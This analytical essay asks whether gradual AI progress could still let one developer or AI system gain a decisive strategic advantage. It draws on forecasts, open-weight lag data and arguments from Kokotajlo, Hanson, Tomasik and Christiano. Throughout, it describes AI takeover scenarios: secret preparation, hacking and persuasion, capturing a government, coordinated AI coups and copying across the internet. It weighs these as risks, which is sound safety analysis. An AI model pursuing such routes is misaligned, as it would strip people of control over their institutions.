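In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on other subjects, missed by the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had expected faster progress than most. He predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, and they reached 94 percent by September.

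Sarma and colleagues describe two large surveys of AI researchers, conducted a year apart. Between the two, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

Smooth progress can also produce misses like these. Suppose a forecaster expects task length to keep growing at its historical rate of 3.3-fold a year, but it grows steadily at tenfold a year instead. After 18 months, the forecast gain is 6-fold and the actual gain is about 32-fold, roughly five times the forecast.

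In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her central guess to 24 in case progress had sped up. She gave a one in five chance to anything above 40 hours. By March she thought the forecast was much too conservative, and the November figure of about a working week is right at the edge of her range.

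Sarma and her colleagues suggest that governments watch for warning signs, including AI that can complete multiweek software projects on its own. If the latest rate of progress measured by METR holds, AI will go from completing one-week tasks half the time to completing two-week tasks half the time in less than four months.

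## Would a lead in capability be enough to dominate the world?

To dominate the world, an AI would need computers, money and weapons, or influence over the people who have them. Being able to do a week of programming on its own doesn't by itself give it any of these. The Bugatti objection could therefore be right about domination even if it were wrong about jumps in capability.

### One machine against everybody else

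Vinding thinks people should compare a superintelligent machine with the whole economy instead of one human expert, because people get most of their power from working together and using machines. The economy already does countless things that no expert could do alone, so in one sense it is a superintelligence. A new machine would have to overtake all of it, including technology that people built to serve them and, in some cases, to be provably secure. Vinding considers this highly unlikely for any single machine, though he doesn't dismiss the risk.

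He also thinks physical limits restrict what cleverness can achieve more than people assume. Most engines and power plants already reach 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency can double only once or twice more. An AI that needed much more energy would have to build more power plants, which takes time and materials. This is a good argument against explosive industrial growth, but a weaker one against a takeover, because an AI could take control of existing power plants.

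J. Storrs Hall argues that an AI working alone would have to outgrow the world economy, which Tomasik finds one of the more convincing arguments against a sudden takeover. Tomasik adds that power-hungry people usually go into finance, lobbying or technology instead of plotting alone to take over the world. An AI might behave differently if it found a strategy no one has thought of, but he doubts this would happen.

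How long an AI business would take to outgrow the world economy depends on how quickly it doubles in size. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of about $100 billion by July 2026, while the world produces somewhat more than $100 trillion a year. Revenue isn't the same as output, but the ratio is roughly a thousand, or ten doublings. A business with their combined revenue that doubled every year would take about ten years to match today's world economy, which would give governments plenty of time to respond. If it doubled every month, it would take about ten months.

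Robin Hanson doubts that any project could grow that fast on its own. Much of his debate with Yudkowsky was about whether growth would be local, with one project improving mainly through its own discoveries, or spread across many organisations that buy from and copy one another. Hanson expects the latter, because no single team finds most of the small insights that good tools need. Tomasik quotes a similar argument from the researcher Anders Sandberg, who says that as knowledge grows, a project needs specialists in more fields, so a small group can't get far ahead in all of them.

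Sandberg's point is somewhat weaker now that one language model can work in most of those fields. Hanson's point holds up better. A company that stopped trading would lose access to other people's chips and electricity as well as their ideas, just as a Bugatti in the Stone Age would have had no supply of petrol.

### Could an AI take over without outgrowing the economy?

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to overcome all this resistance. In *Superintelligence*, he suggests that an AI could gain such a lead through skills such as hacking, persuasion and weapons research, and that it might prepare in secret before acting openly. He thinks a takeoff lasting days or weeks would probably be over before a second project could begin its own. If takeoffs lasted decades, many projects could go through them at the same time.

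In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a reassessment of his 2019 essay on decisive strategic advantage (DSA), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, points out that small groups often gain control of large ones. Economic size may therefore matter less than Hall suggests. Kokotajlo imagines a company gaining control of the US government through some underhand methods and through lobbying and activism made more effective by its technology, rather than by fighting a war. He usually assumes that the company's own AI systems have already taken over the company.

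A commenter on the review suggests using economic size to set an upper bound on the lead an AI would need. An AI that controlled more than half of world output could probably conquer the rest by brute force, though far less might be enough. Nobody has a good lower bound. Kokotajlo notes that a leader with enough of an advantage may still be too cautious or too ethical to use it. Tomasik gives the example of the United States, which didn't bomb the Soviet Union during the several years after 1945 when it alone had nuclear weapons. He adds that AI could make surveillance so effective that a monopoly might last without a war.

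Today, nuclear weapons make it harder for one country to dominate the others by force. Two guests interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez argue that AI would struggle to make a first strike reliable enough, because an attacker can't test it on the real target. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, although hackers might reach the networks that connect leaders to their weapons. If an attacker had an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of a country's ten missile submarines, it would have only a 60 percent chance of destroying them all. Raising that to 95 percent would require a 99.5 percent chance against each submarine.

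Nuclear deterrence makes conquest by a country with a modest lead in AI look unlikely. It offers less protection against Kokotajlo's scenario, in which an AI gains influence inside a government that already has nuclear weapons. Deterrence also depends on the attacker fearing retaliation, and an AI with copies in many countries may not fear it.

### What is a six-month lead worth?

Suppose one developer stays six months ahead of its closest rival. If capability doubles every *T* months, the leader is 2^(6/*T*) times as capable as the rival.

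| Time for ability to double | Six-month lead | Three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 8 times |

How much a six-month lead over a rival matters depends on how fast ability grows. If ability doubles every two years, the rival is close behind and could probably defend itself. If it doubles every month, the leader has 64 times the rival's ability, even though neither developer has made a jump. Smooth progress therefore doesn't guarantee that competitors stay close in ability.

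But the example treats ability as one number, and a 64-fold lead could take different forms. A leader that can run 64 times as many AI workers has a large research workforce. If its AI can instead finish tasks 64 times as long, a rival may be able to do much of the same work by splitting it into smaller pieces. The example also includes only one rival, whereas the leader would have to dominate everyone, including governments with no leading AI of their own. Its most doubtful assumption is that the lead stays at six months while everything else speeds up.

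Kokotajlo's 2019 essay relied on a similar assumption. He imagined a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a 30-year technological lead during the Industrial Revolution was plausibly enough for world domination, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough in the faster takeoff. Technological leads of that length are fairly common, so a smooth takeoff could produce a decisive strategic advantage if one project kept its lead for a few years.

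Nobody took over the world during the Industrial Revolution, though a commenter thinks the European empires came close. Kokotajlo attributed this to spies and imitators, who had decades to work and a whole economy to steal from. An AI company might need to keep its secrets for only a few years, or even months.

He later decided that he had made a serious mistake about how easily a project could keep its lead. He had confused the number of ideas a project keeps secret with the time its rivals need to catch up. Suppose a project has 100 secret ideas and its rivals discover 50 a year, which puts it two years ahead. If everyone starts discovering ideas ten times as fast, those 100 ideas put it only about ten weeks ahead. The project would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay two years ahead.

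Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if every project relies on its own discoveries. If the leader instead gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

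If all progress is private, the lead stays at six months, but as the doubling time falls from two years to one month, the leader goes from 1.2 times ahead to 64 times ahead. If nearly all progress is shared, the leader stays about 1.2 times ahead, and the lead shrinks to about a week by the time ability doubles every month. Whether smooth progress can produce a decisive lead therefore depends heavily on Hanson's question of whether growth is local or distributed.

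Kokotajlo concedes that the correction leads to nearly the opposite of his original conclusion, although he still thinks a decisive lead is possible. He thinks a company would probably get one if it did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Research may also speed up more than spying does. A spy who takes six months to steal a design won't gain much if the company replaces its designs every month. Kokotajlo expects this to help the leader but isn't sure it would be enough. He also quotes Christiano, who agrees that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily but doubts that a company could.

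### How long do leads last now?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give some evidence of how quickly rivals catch up. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports when a publicly available closed model, one offered only through its owner's services, first reached the same score on an index of AI ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

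Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's index shows an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate a lag of 4.4 months, and says this means closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. That ratio assumes a doubling time of 5.5 months. With METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the ratio would be about 2.3, still far below 64.

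The lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers tune their models to tests they can see, in which case the longer gap is probably more accurate. Cybersecurity is one of the skills an AI would be most likely to need in a takeover, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag there than Epoch AI's overall average.

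Raschka's figures also provide a rough test of Kokotajlo's correction. If developers share most of their progress, lags measured in days should shrink as progress speeds up. METR's doubling time has fallen from about 210 days to about 110, but the lags show no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. At the older doubling time, a lag of 93 days meant that the leader could do tasks about 1.4 times as long, and now it means about 1.8 times. Three releases are too few to be sure, but the leaders' advantage in ability may be growing without any increase in their lead in days.

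The true leads may also be longer. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and a company trying to dominate the world would have good reason not to release its best one. Anyone who downloads Kimi also needs chips to run it, and a rival with an equally good model but a hundredth of the chips could run only about a hundredth as many copies.

### Do institutions set the pace?

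The world might respond slowly even to a developer with a large lead. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of social change will depend more on people and organisations than on progress in AI. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But when they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

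Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, while clinical trials would still take years. But they add that people could reform drug testing too. They criticise those, including some of the AI industry's strongest critics, who assume that a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles.

Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They called AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, which allows for enormous effects. Like Vinding, they cared more about power than intelligence, and they defined power as the ability to change one's environment. They had also looked at about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied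 on decades-old statistical methods. They concluded that safety concerns slow the spread of AI where mistakes have serious consequences.

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, replied in 2025 that the boldest users will determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital may take years to approve a program that predicts sepsis, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies already used their newest models in their own work, and 51 percent of government employees in one survey used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department had just signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies.

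As an argument about takeover, this is fairly strong. Drug trials and factories could stay slow while AI systems gained a lot of influence in a few laboratories and ministries. But the figures on use don't show how much authority people had given AI. A doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion can ignore the answer. Influence grows much faster when people let AI systems act without checking their work.

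The two sides also disagree about persuasion, which could turn intelligence into power without any new factories. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not become meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections, where chance limits how well anyone can do. The AI Futures Project accepts that there are limits but sees no reason why they should be at the human level. It points out that human forecasting has improved repeatedly since the 1980s, as researchers found unusually good forecasters and better ways to combine their predictions.

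If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasion, an AI in a data centre would have to gain power mostly by slower means. If they are wrong, the AI could persuade the people who run the mines and power stations that Vinding describes, so those would offer less protection.

### Does gradual progress remove the danger?

Neither side in this exchange expects a single moment when AI suddenly starts improving itself. The AI Futures Project compares its forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps at the scale of a millimetre but is very steep.

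Gradual progress does give people time to learn from mild failures and build defences. The AI researcher Yann LeCun makes this case in a podcast interview analysed in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which uses language models to map guests' arguments. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. He also expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages from hostile AI, much like a spam filter, the tool that takes over the world in Gloor's story.

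Koçak and colleagues compare LeCun's reasoning with Roman Yampolskiy's. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure. As LeCun says, people have developed many successful countermeasures in the past, but only against threats that some people survived.

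Having many AI systems would protect people only if the systems didn't all fail together. Suppose ten systems each have a 10 percent chance of turning against their owners. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If the systems are copies of one model with the same flaw, it could be close to 10 percent. By the time Kokotajlo wrote his review, the disaster he found most plausible was something like a coup, in which powerful AI systems would decide together that the time had come to take over. He took the idea partly from Christiano, and it doesn't require any system to be far ahead of the others.

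A takeover doesn't have to be sudden either. Tomasik imagines a human-level AI copying itself across the internet and writes that "No 'foom' is required." He also doubts that a balance of power between AI systems would last. People would eventually have to hand over control to something that thinks faster, and one system or alliance might then dominate the others. Unlike a king, an AI ruler could reprogram its servants to want to obey, so it would have little reason to fear a rebellion.

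People could also lose control without a takeover or any AI plotting against them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Each decision to replace people with AI in these roles might be sensible on its own, but together these decisions would give institutions less reason to care what people want. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, could neglect schools and hospitals without losing much income.

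This outcome isn't inevitable, because voters could use the power they still have to protect themselves. But the Bugatti objection gives no reason to doubt it, since every step toward it could be small.

Christiano is an even clearer example of a gradualist who expects danger. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible.

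Paul Christiano said in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. He gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. When he recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, he said the AI industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (quoted in Gibbs, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, 2026).

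These forecasts seem to conflict with the slow takeoff he considered most likely in 2018. World output has not recently doubled over four years, so if superintelligence arrived within a year and output then doubled in a single year, the takeoff would count as fast by his test. But he never ruled out a fast takeoff, and his warning doesn't depend on a jump. He thinks that if AI rapidly improves itself, people will quite likely lose control along the way, and that companies may not notice in time.

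Christiano also worries about theft, which would stop a leader from dominating but could make everyone less safe. A company with a secure three-month lead could pause for up to three months to fix a dangerous model without falling behind. If a rival could steal the model at any time, the company might not dare to pause. He therefore wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.
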